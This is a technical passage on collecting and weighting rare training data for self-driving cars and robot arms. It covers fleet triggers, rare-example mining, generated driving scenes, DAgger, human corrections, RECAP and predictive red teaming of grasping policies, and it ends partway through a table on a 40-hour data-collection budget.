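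However, the simulator has its own training distribution. If its predictions drift back towards familiar scenery, as those of world action models did, it could replace an unfamiliar counter with the familiar table, making the test easier when it should be hard. It might also show a gripper lifting a bottle that would slip in reality.

Teams have to compare the simulator with real trials, and a high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, yet every simulated rate is 30 points too high. Teams could use that simulator to pick the best of the three policies, but not to judge whether that policy is good enough to use.

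How well simulation agrees with real-world tests can also depend on the condition being tested. When Wang, Hu and colleagues tested π0, Fast-WAM and ST-WAM, the policies' robustness rankings in conventional simulation matched those on the real arm under new lighting, but not with a new background. These results may not apply to learned simulators.

A team can correct for a simulator's bias with a small number of real trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team then recreates 50 of those situations on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 62% of them, compared with 78% of the matching simulated runs. The simulated success rate was 16 points too high in these 50 situations, so the team subtracts 16 points from the original 80% to get a corrected estimate of 64%.

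How much the simulated runs help depends on how often simulated and real results agree in individual runs. If 12 of the 50 pairs disagree, ten in one direction and two in the other, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 50 real trials alone would have given almost the same margin, so the 1,000 simulated runs added almost no precision. If only three pairs disagree, the margin falls to about 7 points. For a new tabletop or a transparent bottle, the team has to repeat the check with real examples, because results that agree on familiar objects may not agree on new ones.

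## Collecting and generating rare driving data

When tests or crashes expose a weakness, engineers usually want more recordings of the situations that trigger it. A fleet's cameras record far more than a company can upload or label, and almost all of it shows ordinary driving. The company must pick out the few useful seconds, find more like them, or generate artificial ones.

### From the car to a new release

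A trigger is a rule in the car's software that saves a short recording when a specified event occurs. Simple triggers save one when the car brakes hard or the driver takes over from the software. Others save one when two models disagree, for example when one detects a pedestrian and the other does not.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*, Tesla's cars save snapshots after a crash and whenever they encounter conditions set by Tesla's engineers, such as a particular manoeuvre or object. Green, an outside hacker quoted in the article, says that the cars upload snapshots over Wi-Fi, also try the mobile network after a crash, and then delete them from their 32 GB of storage. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says that the company collects video clips for fleet learning only in limited scenarios and that each clip is several megabytes.

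These limits are tight. Eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video per second would fill 32 GB in less than two hours. A 5 MB clip would hold one second of that video, so a longer clip of the same size would have to leave out some cameras or lose detail.

Triggers also save many scenes that nobody needs. At the rate Tesla claims, its fleet drives about 206 million miles a day. Suppose a trigger for overturned lorries fires by mistake once every 1,000 miles, and a real overturned lorry appears once every 10 million miles. Tesla would receive about 206,000 false clips a day and at most 21 real ones, so it would have to search the uploads again to find the real ones.

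Tesla can also look for cases where its software would have acted differently from the human driver. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla describes a "shadow mode", in which features run in the background without controlling the car. Comparing the software with the driver needs no labels, but it doesn't show which of them was right, and it misses hazards that both overlook. Shadow mode is also open-loop, so it can't show what would have happened after the software's first mistake.

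Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* illustrates the rest of the cycle with a bicycle mounted on a car, which confused Tesla's network. Tesla had its fleet search for other scenes with a bicycle on or near a car. Labelling staff separated bicycles with riders from those on racks, and Tesla could then retrain the network and run it in shadow mode. Arrow is an electronics distributor retelling Tesla's own example, so its account isn't an independent test of the process.

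Waymo's cycle starts with a model called the Critic, which flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Riders and local communities report problems too. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the flagged events, trains the driving model on it and checks the result in simulation. Before a major release, it applies the twelve acceptance criteria in its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

Waymo claims that this cycle lets it systematically address the long tail of rare scenarios, but it gives no before-and-after figures for them. Its cars have repeatedly failed in closed freeway lanes, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim.

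Waymo also says that without a discerning Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo built the driving model, the simulator and the Critic on the same foundation model. If that model represents deep water and a wet road in nearly the same way, the car may drive into a flood and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Passenger complaints don't depend on the foundation model, so they can expose mistakes the Critic misses.

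### Searching for similar scenes

To find more scenes like a recorded failure, engineers can convert every image into an embedding, a feature vector that is similar for similar images. They then compare the vector q of the example with the vector f of each stored image:

similarity = (q · f) / (‖q‖ ‖f‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Networks such as CLIP learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so an engineer can also search by typing "bicycle on a roof rack".

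An embedding of a whole street scene may barely change when a small object appears. Searching image crops of individual objects helps, but only if the detector found those objects. A single image also can't represent a sequence, such as an officer raising a hand just before a bus hides him.

Engineers can search for unusual scenes without knowing in advance what they contain. *VLMine* (2024) uses a vision-language model to describe images in keywords and looks for uncommon keywords. A simple score for a keyword would be the negative natural log of the share of images that contain it. If "car" appears in 90% of images and "horse" in 0.01%, "car" scores 0.1 and "horse" scores 9.2. Averaging the scores of all the keywords in an image would hide one horse among twenty cars and signs, so the search should focus on each image's least common keywords.

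Xu and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the rarity of driving scenes from 0 to 100. The highest-rated tenth of their long-tail dataset averaged about 93. The ratings also reflect risk and complexity, so they measure how unusual and difficult a scene seems, not how often it occurs.

Training on these selected scenes raised a driving model's human-based score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10, on a separate set of rare scenes. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same amount of random driving, so the gain may not come from the scenes' rarity.

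### Uncertain, hard and rare examples

Uncertainty sampling gives people the examples to label for which the current model's predictions are least certain. For a classifier, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy H of its class probabilities, which also appears in the formula for disagreement within an ensemble. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the model gives each 50%, and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99%.

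Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, used disagreement among five detectors:

v = (1/N) Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²

Here N is the number of detectors, sⱼ is the confidence of detector j, and s̄ is the average confidence. A detector that misses the object counts as zero. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 give v = 0.18, so the object ranks high for labelling. If all five detectors classify a sofa as a car with 95% confidence, v is zero. It is also zero if all five miss the sofa, in which case there is no box to send to a person. Uncertainty sampling therefore misses confident errors, as do many onboard monitors.

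It also selects examples that are hard but not useful. A parked car behind a hedge may return only three lidar points, and labelling a thousand such cars won't supply the missing data. The detector may also be uncertain about a flatbed trailer in full view, but probably because it has seen too few examples, which labelling can fix. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept an uncertain object only if it had more than 200 lidar points and was less than 50 metres away. The filter is crude because it discards distant objects that may be both rare and worth learning to detect, such as a mattress on a freeway.

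Their other method scores rarity directly. It takes a detector's features for each object, x, and estimates how densely the known objects cluster around that point:

rarity = −log p(x)

To estimate p(x), they used a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible function from the features to values z that follow a standard bell curve. The density is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

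The last term corrects for stretching. If a single feature varies twice as widely as the bell curve, then z = x/2, and the density at x is half the density at z because the same probability covers twice the range.

The rarest objects by this score included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Bounding boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly also scored high, so a person needs to check the high-scoring examples. Training on a wrong label can do more harm than leaving the example out. The score also rose for vehicles recorded in a different, mostly rainy area, so after a distribution shift, a rarity search may return thousands of ordinary cars in the rain.

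Both methods can select many near-copies of the same scene. Core-set selection avoids this by choosing a set S of examples that leaves no other example far from a chosen one:

choose S to minimise the largest value, over all x, of min d(x, s) for s in S

In practice, an algorithm repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already chosen. If a labelled example is at 0 and unlabelled ones are at 1, 2, 9 and 10, it picks 10 and then 2. The largest distance from any remaining example to its nearest chosen one is never more than twice the smallest possible with that many chosen examples. But an image taken through a muddy lens may be the farthest, so this method can also waste labels.

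### Selected and random data at the same budget

Jiang and colleagues compared selection methods on the Waymo Open Dataset. They started with a detector trained on 10% of the training scenes and hid the labels in the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 vehicle tracks for labelling, about 3% of the tracks in those scenes. A track follows one vehicle through a whole scene, and labelling tools make it cheaper to label a track than to label each frame separately. The detector labelled the remaining vehicles.

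The researchers treated vehicles longer than 7 metres as the rare group.

| Selection method | Large vehicles among those chosen (%) | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 | 0.873 |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.7 | 0.869 |
| Disagreement, with hard objects removed | 24.6 | 0.886 |
| Rarity score | 30.6 | 0.882 |

Selecting by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as random selection but didn't improve the detector overall, while removing the hard objects did. The rarity score improved results much more for large vehicles, with an average precision of 0.483 compared with 0.355 for random selection.

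The researchers also used the hidden labels to find vehicles for which the detector's output was wrong or uncertain. Training on those gave 0.865 overall and 0.341 for large vehicles, both slightly below random selection. A company that collects only examples its model currently gets wrong may therefore spend its labelling budget on objects that are distant, occluded or ambiguous.

Combining the rarity score and the filter for hard objects with a stronger automatic labeller for the unselected vehicles raised the score for large vehicles to 0.571. With twice the labelling budget, the detector matched one trained on all the human labels. Random selection didn't use the stronger labeller, so the fairest comparison is still between 0.483 and 0.355.

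That is good evidence for selecting rare data, but only when it is moderately rare. Large vehicles made up 2.6% of a random sample, whereas a driver may go years without seeing an overturned lorry, and a search can't find one if the pool doesn't contain any.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Once a company has labelled some rare examples, it can show them to the model more often or give their loss more weight. Repeating an example 20 times has the same effect on the average loss as weighting its loss by 20, although the two methods can produce different amounts of noise during training.

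A common rule makes each class's weight proportional to 1/n, where n is its number of examples. This can be extreme, so some engineers use the "effective number" of examples instead:

E = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β)

The idea is that new examples increasingly repeat earlier ones. With β = 0.999, the effective count E is about 10 for ten examples and about 1,000 for 10,000. Weighting by 1/E therefore gives each rare-class example about 100 times the weight of a common one, instead of the 1,000 times that weighting by the inverse of the raw count would give.

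Extra weight can cause false alarms in ordinary driving. Suppose one wet patch in 1,000 is deep water, and a certain dark appearance is 50 times as likely with deep water as with a shallow puddle. The probability that a dark patch is deep is

(50 × 0.001) / (50 × 0.001 + 0.999) = 4.8%

Suppose that among patches of water that look alike, 1 in 20 is deep and the rest are harmless. If engineers repeat every deep-water example 20 times in the training data, the model learns that such a patch has about a 50% chance of being deep, instead of 5%. A car that brakes when the chance reaches 10% would then brake for every such patch.

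Engineers can correct this by dividing the model's odds by 20, which returns the estimate to 4.8%. They can then decide separately how cautious the car should be. The correction is much harder for an end-to-end policy, which outputs a path rather than a probability of deep water.

Weighting also leaves less training time for common scenes. If rare scenes fill half of each training batch, the model trains on half as many common ones in the same number of steps. Repeating a rare scene 20 times also repeats any error in its label 20 times.

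Choosing data too narrowly can also reduce accuracy on common objects. When Jiang and colleagues selected the vehicles with the largest predicted boxes, average precision reached 0.498 for large vehicles but was 0.871 for regular ones, compared with 0.881 after random selection. Selecting data by the broader rarity score gave 0.888 on regular vehicles, so better performance on rare objects doesn't always make performance on common ones worse.

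### Editing recorded drives

*HelloWorld* (2026) points out that driving logs contain only the routes and traffic that cars encountered. They can't show what the cameras would have recorded if a car had swerved. Engineers can fill some of these gaps by editing a log, for example by placing a lorry in an empty lane.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that many reported benefits of generated data came from extra training. Earlier studies often trained a detector on generated images and then on real ones, but compared it with a detector trained on real images for only half as long. A detector trained only on real data for the same total time reached an mAP of 38.4 on nuScenes, while detectors that also used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

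Zeng and colleagues' own method inserts three-dimensional models of vehicles and other objects into recorded scenes. A driving world model, a network that generates video of how a street scene develops, then adds realistic shadows and reflections. The researchers added 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones and also tested pasting objects in without the realistic rendering. The table gives mAP at their higher image resolution.

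| Training length | Real data only | Objects pasted in | Objects rendered by the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

With normal training, the edited scenes added 4.6 points, and simple pasting gave most of that. With longer training, the gain fell to 1.4 points. These scores are averages over ordinary nuScenes scenes, so they don't measure how well the detector handles rare events.

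*M4World* (2026) tested detection of a rare object, a truck carrying trees whose branches hide almost its whole body from behind. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips and 500 generated ones found 69.7% of these trucks. The paper calls this a substantial improvement and reports that performance on regular scenes stayed about the same, at 66.8% mAP. The world model needed a few real clips of these trucks before it could generate more.

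### Reconstructing the missing views

Another approach builds a three-dimensional model of a recorded street and renders it from new positions. Gaussian splatting represents the street as many small translucent blobs and adjusts their positions and colours until the rendered images match the recording. It works well close to the original route, but it can't reconstruct a side street that the cameras never recorded.

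*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to turn single-camera videos of rare events into the several views that a self-driving car needs. The system estimates how the camera moved, projects the visible parts of the street into the missing views and generates the rest. This could make ordinary dashcam footage usable for training.

They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a VLA driving model, and tested it twice on each of 53 rare events in a closed-loop simulator. A higher driving score is better.

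| Fine-tuning data | Driving score | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1 |
| Rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0 |
| Rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0 |

The rare clips account for only about 0.03 of the 0.21 gain that the paper highlights, a rise from 0.534 to 0.748 with generated views. Random driving data had already raised the score to 0.716.

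The fall in collisions from 11.1% to zero may rest on very few events. The published rates of 11.1% and 5.6% match two and one collisions out of 18. If there were only 18 cases, a policy with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

Adding rare driving data can make a policy worse at a particular rare situation. Rare clips from Waymo's dataset helped with cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699, while the average stayed at 0.748. Liu and colleagues explain that the test had many intersections with cones or people directing traffic, and Waymo's clips contained too few of them.

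In the same experiment, a policy trained on generated side views scored almost as well as one trained on real ones, even though the generated views were inaccurate. In scenes that the generator hadn't trained on, the two side views used by the policy differed from the real images by about 22% to 24% of the full brightness range, which is a large error. The front view was real in both cases, and the side views may have had little effect on the score.

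### Generating scenes from a prompt

World models can also generate events that no car in the fleet has recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the traffic or type a request, and the model produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a person dressed as a T. rex. Wayve has also developed a series of driving world models, called GAIA.

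Waymo's examples demonstrate variety and control, but the company doesn't report whether training on them made its cars drive better. One shows a flooded cul-de-sac. Two months after Waymo published it, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. The accident shows that a company can generate scenes of a hazard before its cars can handle it. It doesn't show that generated floods are useless, because Waymo hasn't said whether its driving software had been trained or tested on them.

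Nvidia's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) provides measurements, although mostly for weather and lighting. The system takes the road layout and vehicle positions from a labelled drive. A language model rewrites the scene description, for example from a clear night to a foggy one, and a world model generates video to match. The original labels still apply because the layout hasn't changed. Another model discards videos with visible faults, such as vanishing objects. This filter removed 3% of the generated videos.

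The researchers trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips and tested it in fog. Its F1 score was 0.524 with real clips alone, 0.551 when they added images altered with simple filters, and 0.573 when they added generated video. The filters gave just over half the gain of generated video with a tiny fraction of the computation. Adding clips also lengthens each pass through the data, so some of both gains may come from extra training. Extra training is less likely to explain generated video's advantage over filters, because the researchers mixed both kinds of image with the real data in the same proportions.

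Adding real recordings improved object detection far more than adding generated video. With 2,000 real clips, generated video raised average precision from 0.299 to 0.337, whereas 20,000 real clips alone gave 0.459. Generated data can still be useful when it would take months to record real examples of a condition such as fog.

None of these results measures driving on real roads. To test whether generated floods help, a company could keep its real flood recordings out of training, then train one model with generated floods and another without them for the same number of steps. It could test both models on the real recordings and have each drive a car towards standing water on a closed track. Realistic-looking video is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result in these tests.

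### The generator's own long tail

A generator trained on driving logs has few examples of rare events to learn from. Generating more videos of an event raises its frequency in the driving system's training set but doesn't add information about how the event happens. For example, if the logs contain only three llamas on the road, a thousand generated llama videos may show only variations on how those three moved.

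Pretraining on other videos, as with Genie 3, reduces this problem because people have filmed many animals and floods that no robotaxi has encountered. But few of those videos come with lidar data. Waymo's model has to infer the lidar data an elephant would produce, and Waymo probably has no real lidar recordings of elephants to check the output against.

Generated scenes can also carry wrong labels. If an engineer asks for an officer who signals "stop" and the generator draws a gesture that means "go", the driving model learns the wrong response. A filter that looks for distorted shapes won't detect this error, because the officer may look realistic. It would also miss a mattress that slides aside when a real one would catch under the car.

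### Failures that set off no trigger

A trigger can only respond to something the car measures or computes. If a car fails to detect a worker in a closed lane and drives past without braking, it makes no sudden movement or change of plan that could trigger a recording. A driverless car also has no driver whose takeover could trigger one.

A larger model can find some of these failures afterwards if the car saved the recording for another reason. The model has more time than the onboard software and can use later frames. For example, if a tyre on the road becomes obvious at 15 metres, the model can trace it back to frames recorded at 60 metres and show that the car detected it too late.

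Companies can also upload random clips and have people review them. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one clip in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clips, which take 500 hours to review at one minute per clip. For a failure that occurs in one clip in 10 million, they need about 30 million.

For anything rarer, the company depends on outside reports, like those from Austin's school district. If nobody reports a failure, the car eventually deletes the recording, and the company counts the drive as uneventful.

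## Collecting manipulation data for variety and recovery

Self-driving companies can search millions of miles of ordinary driving for rare scenes. Robot arms have no fleet of that size recording everyday use, so most of their training data comes from people steering an arm through a task or acting it out with a hand-held gripper. Each demonstration takes a person's time, and the team has to decide what to vary between demonstrations.

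### More places or more repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether new places, new objects or extra repetitions help most. They used a hand-held gripper to record two tasks, pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, 120 with the same object in each of 32 places, and 120 in each of 32 places with a different object in each place.

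They then trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these objects or places, using different shares of the demonstrations, and tested them only on objects or in places missing from the training data. Testers gave up to 3 points for each stage of a task, and the score S is the share of available points the robot earned. For M places, each with its own object, the shortfall roughly followed a power law:

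1 − S ≈ β M^(−γ)

The fitted curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. With 32 places, the policy scored 0.933. Going from 32 to 1,191 places would therefore cut the shortfall from 0.067 to 0.01, so γ is about 0.53, and halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many places. The prediction is a long extrapolation from six data points, and it relies on a formula in which the shortfall can shrink to zero. If gripper faults always lowered the score by 0.02, no number of places would raise it to 0.99.

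Repetitions stopped helping far sooner. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each.

They tried this recipe on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of trials and the charger policy in 90%. The towel policy's success rate had a standard deviation of 17 points across places, but with only five trials per place, chance alone would produce about 15.

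The varied data worked only with a suitable image encoder. The team used a pretrained DINOv2 network and trained it further on the demonstrations. With 32 places and half the demonstrations, this policy scored 0.90 on pouring. It scored 0.03 with an encoder of the same size that had no pretraining, and zero with a frozen DINOv2, which was not trained further. Frozen features had worked well for steering in the VISTA driving tests, but pouring probably needs more precise information about the position of the bottle's mouth.

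Later studies mostly agree that variety matters. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the number of different tasks in pretraining mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task. Variation among demonstrators could make learning harder, however, so a team may want its operators to agree on one method for each task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computation, but the survey notes that controlled studies are still rare. It also reports that a pretrained model needed a third to a fifth as much task data as a model trained for one task, and that this advantage was larger under distribution shift.

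### Homes the robot had never entered

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor to π0 on two-armed wheeled robots. The model's training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in its first training stage came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned web images.

The robots then worked in three real homes that were not in the training data. Their tasks were to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Scores were roughly the percentage of steps completed. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes and did about as well as in the mock rooms used for most of the experiments.

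The team tested the effect of the number of homes by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of different training samples for each version, so versions with more locations had fewer samples from each. Performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, but ten trials for each of four tasks could have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

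Data from a hundred homes was not enough on its own, however. A model trained only on the mobile-robot data from those 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained only on data from the test rooms. The number of locations also understates the variety in the training data, because all six versions had first trained on data from other robots, including arms fixed to tables in many more homes. Even the version with three locations had therefore trained on data from far more than three kitchens.

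### How DAgger collects corrections

Visiting more homes changes where the demonstrations start, but a skilled person rarely shows how to recover from a bad grasp. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, collects the missing corrections:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the team trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs that policy and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every situation the robot reached, the person gives the action they would have taken there.
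4. The team adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the person can control some of the steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

Training on demonstrations alone allows a worst case that grows as εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T the number of steps. DAgger's bound grows only as εT, and the proof considers what happens when the person takes over partway through. Suppose the policy controls the first t steps and the person controls the rest. Letting the policy control one more step changes the outcome only if it chooses a different action from the person at that step. Call the probability of that εₜ. The person takes over immediately afterwards, so the mistake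 costs at most u, the cost of recovering from it. Adding up all T steps gives

extra cost ≤ u (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = uεT

If the policy errs in 1% of the situations it reaches over 200 steps (T), and each error adds at most 5 failed steps (u), the errors add at most 10 failed steps in total. The full guarantee adds a constant to this bound, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee is also weak for mistakes that nobody can undo, because u can then be as large as the number of steps left.

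### Taking over from a working robot

The third step of DAgger is hard to carry out with a real arm. The robots in Physical Intelligence's experiments receive 50 commands per second, and a person can't watch a recording and say what each command should have been. Teams therefore usually let a person take control when the robot is about to fail, correct the problem and hand control back. The log records the camera images, joint positions, commands and who was in control, and somebody marks whether the attempt succeeded.

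This is easier for the person but gives the policy less information than DAgger assumes. The person corrects only the mistakes they notice, and once they take over, the robot no longer reaches the situations its own policy would have caused. The handover can also leave a jerk in the recording, which the policy might learn to copy. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes software that finds and removes these moments. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots with dexterous hands, treats every takeover as a mixture of useful recovery and noise, because the operator's hands rarely start in the same position as the robot's.

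Corrections are also short. If a one-minute attempt contains a three-second correction, the correction makes up 5% of the recorded steps and gets 5% of the weight in the average training loss. Giving it half the total weight would mean counting each of its steps 19 times. But the policy might then make corrections it doesn't need, such as letting go of a cup it was holding securely.

Some teams instead choose which segments to train on. *RaC* (2025) trains a policy first on ordinary demonstrations, then on takeovers in which a person recovers and corrects the mistake. On tasks such as hanging a shirt and sealing a container, it outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data-collection time. *HELP* (2026) keeps the segments of the robot's own attempts in which it makes progress or recovers. After the last round of training, the success rate was above 90% on every task except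 opening a refrigerator. The first round made the robot noticeably slower on three tasks, and a second round made it faster again.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a real workplace, where its policy's success rate fell short of expectations. It recommends human takeovers as a more efficient way to collect recovery data in future, an approach not yet tested there.

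### Learning from successes and failures

A person's corrections can prevent large mistakes, but they don't make a slow policy fast. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces RECAP, a method that combines corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the outcomes of its own attempts.

The robot first attempts the task many times, sometimes with a person correcting it, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The team then trains a second network, the value function V, to predict how many steps remain until success, written as a negative number. A failed attempt gets a large negative value. The advantage of an action measures how much it improved on that prediction:

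A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose V predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops the cup and V predicts 260 remaining steps, the advantage is −50 − 260 + 200 = −110.

During training, the policy receives each action with a text label indicating whether the action's advantage was above a threshold. During deployment, it always receives the positive label, which prompts it to produce higher-advantage actions. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them. Human corrections always get the positive label, which is reasonable only if the corrections are good.

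Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and the more varied laundry task, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which was tested on button-up shirts.

Most of the throughput gain must have come from speed. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, the robot completes only 12.5% more tasks in the same number of attempts, so it would also have to make 78% more attempts per hour to double its throughput. Throughput didn't rise steadily with practice. In box assembly, where each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, throughput dropped after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.

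Another experiment, closer to the problem of rare failures, started with a T-shirt laid in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. At up to 200 seconds per attempt, removing this one known failure could have taken up to 67 hours of robot time. The robot practised from the same starting position used in the test, so the result doesn't show what it would do with a different shirt on a different table.

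Later systems need less human supervision. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), vision-language models supervise the practice and judge whether each attempt succeeded. The average success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to human assessors. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) pools experience from a fleet of working robots, which could eventually give robot arms something like car companies' driving logs. Such a fleet would also record many weak attempts. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.7, a later model in the same family, also receives information about each recorded episode, so that lower-quality data improves it rather than harming it.

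### Predicting which change will break a policy

A robot improves in the conditions where it practises, so the team still has to choose those conditions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the conditions where a robot performs poorly without setting up each one on the real robot.

The researchers' policy had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations on a pink table and succeeded about 65% of the time. They took 100 images from the start of recorded attempts and used an image generator to edit them, for example by turning the table blue or adding a person beside it. A vision-language model discarded edits that didn't match the request.

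They then measured how far the policy's internal features for each edited image were from those for familiar images, and flagged the image if the distance exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to flag about 35% of unedited images, matching the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted success rate for a change is the share of edited images that are not flagged, so if 90 of 100 are flagged, the prediction is 10%.

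The researchers checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 real trials covering 12 changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that a person standing nearby would reduce success only slightly and that a different table height would reduce it a lot. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%. Unfamiliarity predicted individual failures poorly in the box-closing task that Agia and colleagues used to test their monitor, but it seems more useful for ranking conditions.

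Majumdar and colleagues then spent about an hour collecting 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and a new table height. After further training on this data, the policy's success rates in those conditions were two to seven times as high. They were also two to five times as high under light and table colours that the new data didn't include.

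These are large gains from three hours of work, but the experiment didn't include a policy trained on 300 extra demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the worst conditions. Edited images also can't capture a change that isn't visible on camera, such as a heavier bottle.

Collecting more data doesn't always help most in the condition with the lowest success rate. In LIBERO-Plus, extra training data almost eliminated failures from camera changes but barely helped with new starting poses, even though the poses had the lower success rate. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) estimates how quickly performance improves with more data for each kind of change, so a team can collect the next batch where it should help most.

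### Edited images, simulation and human video

Image editing can also create training data. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes methods that add objects to recorded scenes or replace the background while keeping the robot's original movements. This works if the edit only changes the tablecloth under a mug, because the correct reach for the mug stays the same. If the edit moves the mug, the recorded reach is wrong, and the team needs a new movement as well as a new image.

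A simulator can produce both. It can place the mug anywhere, move the camera and check whether the arm succeeded. Teams often mix simulated and real demonstrations with the loss that *HyperSim* (2026) gives:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

Here α is the probability that a training example comes from the simulator. Suppose a team has 10,000 simulated demonstrations and 100 real ones. If it combined them without reweighting, about 1% of the examples would be real. With α = 0.9, 10% are real, and each real demonstration appears about 11 times as often as each simulated one. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data helped considerably even when it differed noticeably from the real scene, and that varied simulations could help a policy in real situations missing from its training data. Simulators are least reliable for contact with soft or slippery things, so simulated data may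 help less with a bag of rice than with a wooden block.

Videos of people show real contact in real homes, but they don't record the commands a robot would need. One solution is to learn only image features from the videos. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that R3M, a network pretrained this way, raised manipulation success by more than 20% compared with training from scratch. EgoVLA instead tracks the wrist and fingers, converts their movements into robot movements, and then trains on a few robot demonstrations.

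Human video seems to work better for models already trained on a wide range of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the benefit of human video grew with the variety of the pretraining data. But on one unfamiliar task involving eggs, more varied pretraining didn't help, and the model improved only after training on human videos of that task.

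### Dividing forty hours

Suppose a team has 40 hours to teach an arm the mouse task. Each demonstration takes one minute, and setting up in a new place with a new mouse takes 30 minutes. The next table shows scores estimated from the curve for that task, using a shortfall of 0.067 at 32 places and γ = 0.53. The estimates assume that demonstrations beyond 50 per place add nothing.

| Plan | Places | Demonstrations per place | Hours of demonstrations and set-up | Estimated score |
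|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many repetitions | 10 | 200 | 38 | 0.88 |
| Many places | 30 | 50 | 40 | 0.93 |
| Many places, then corrections | 24 | 50 | 32 | 0.92 before corrections |

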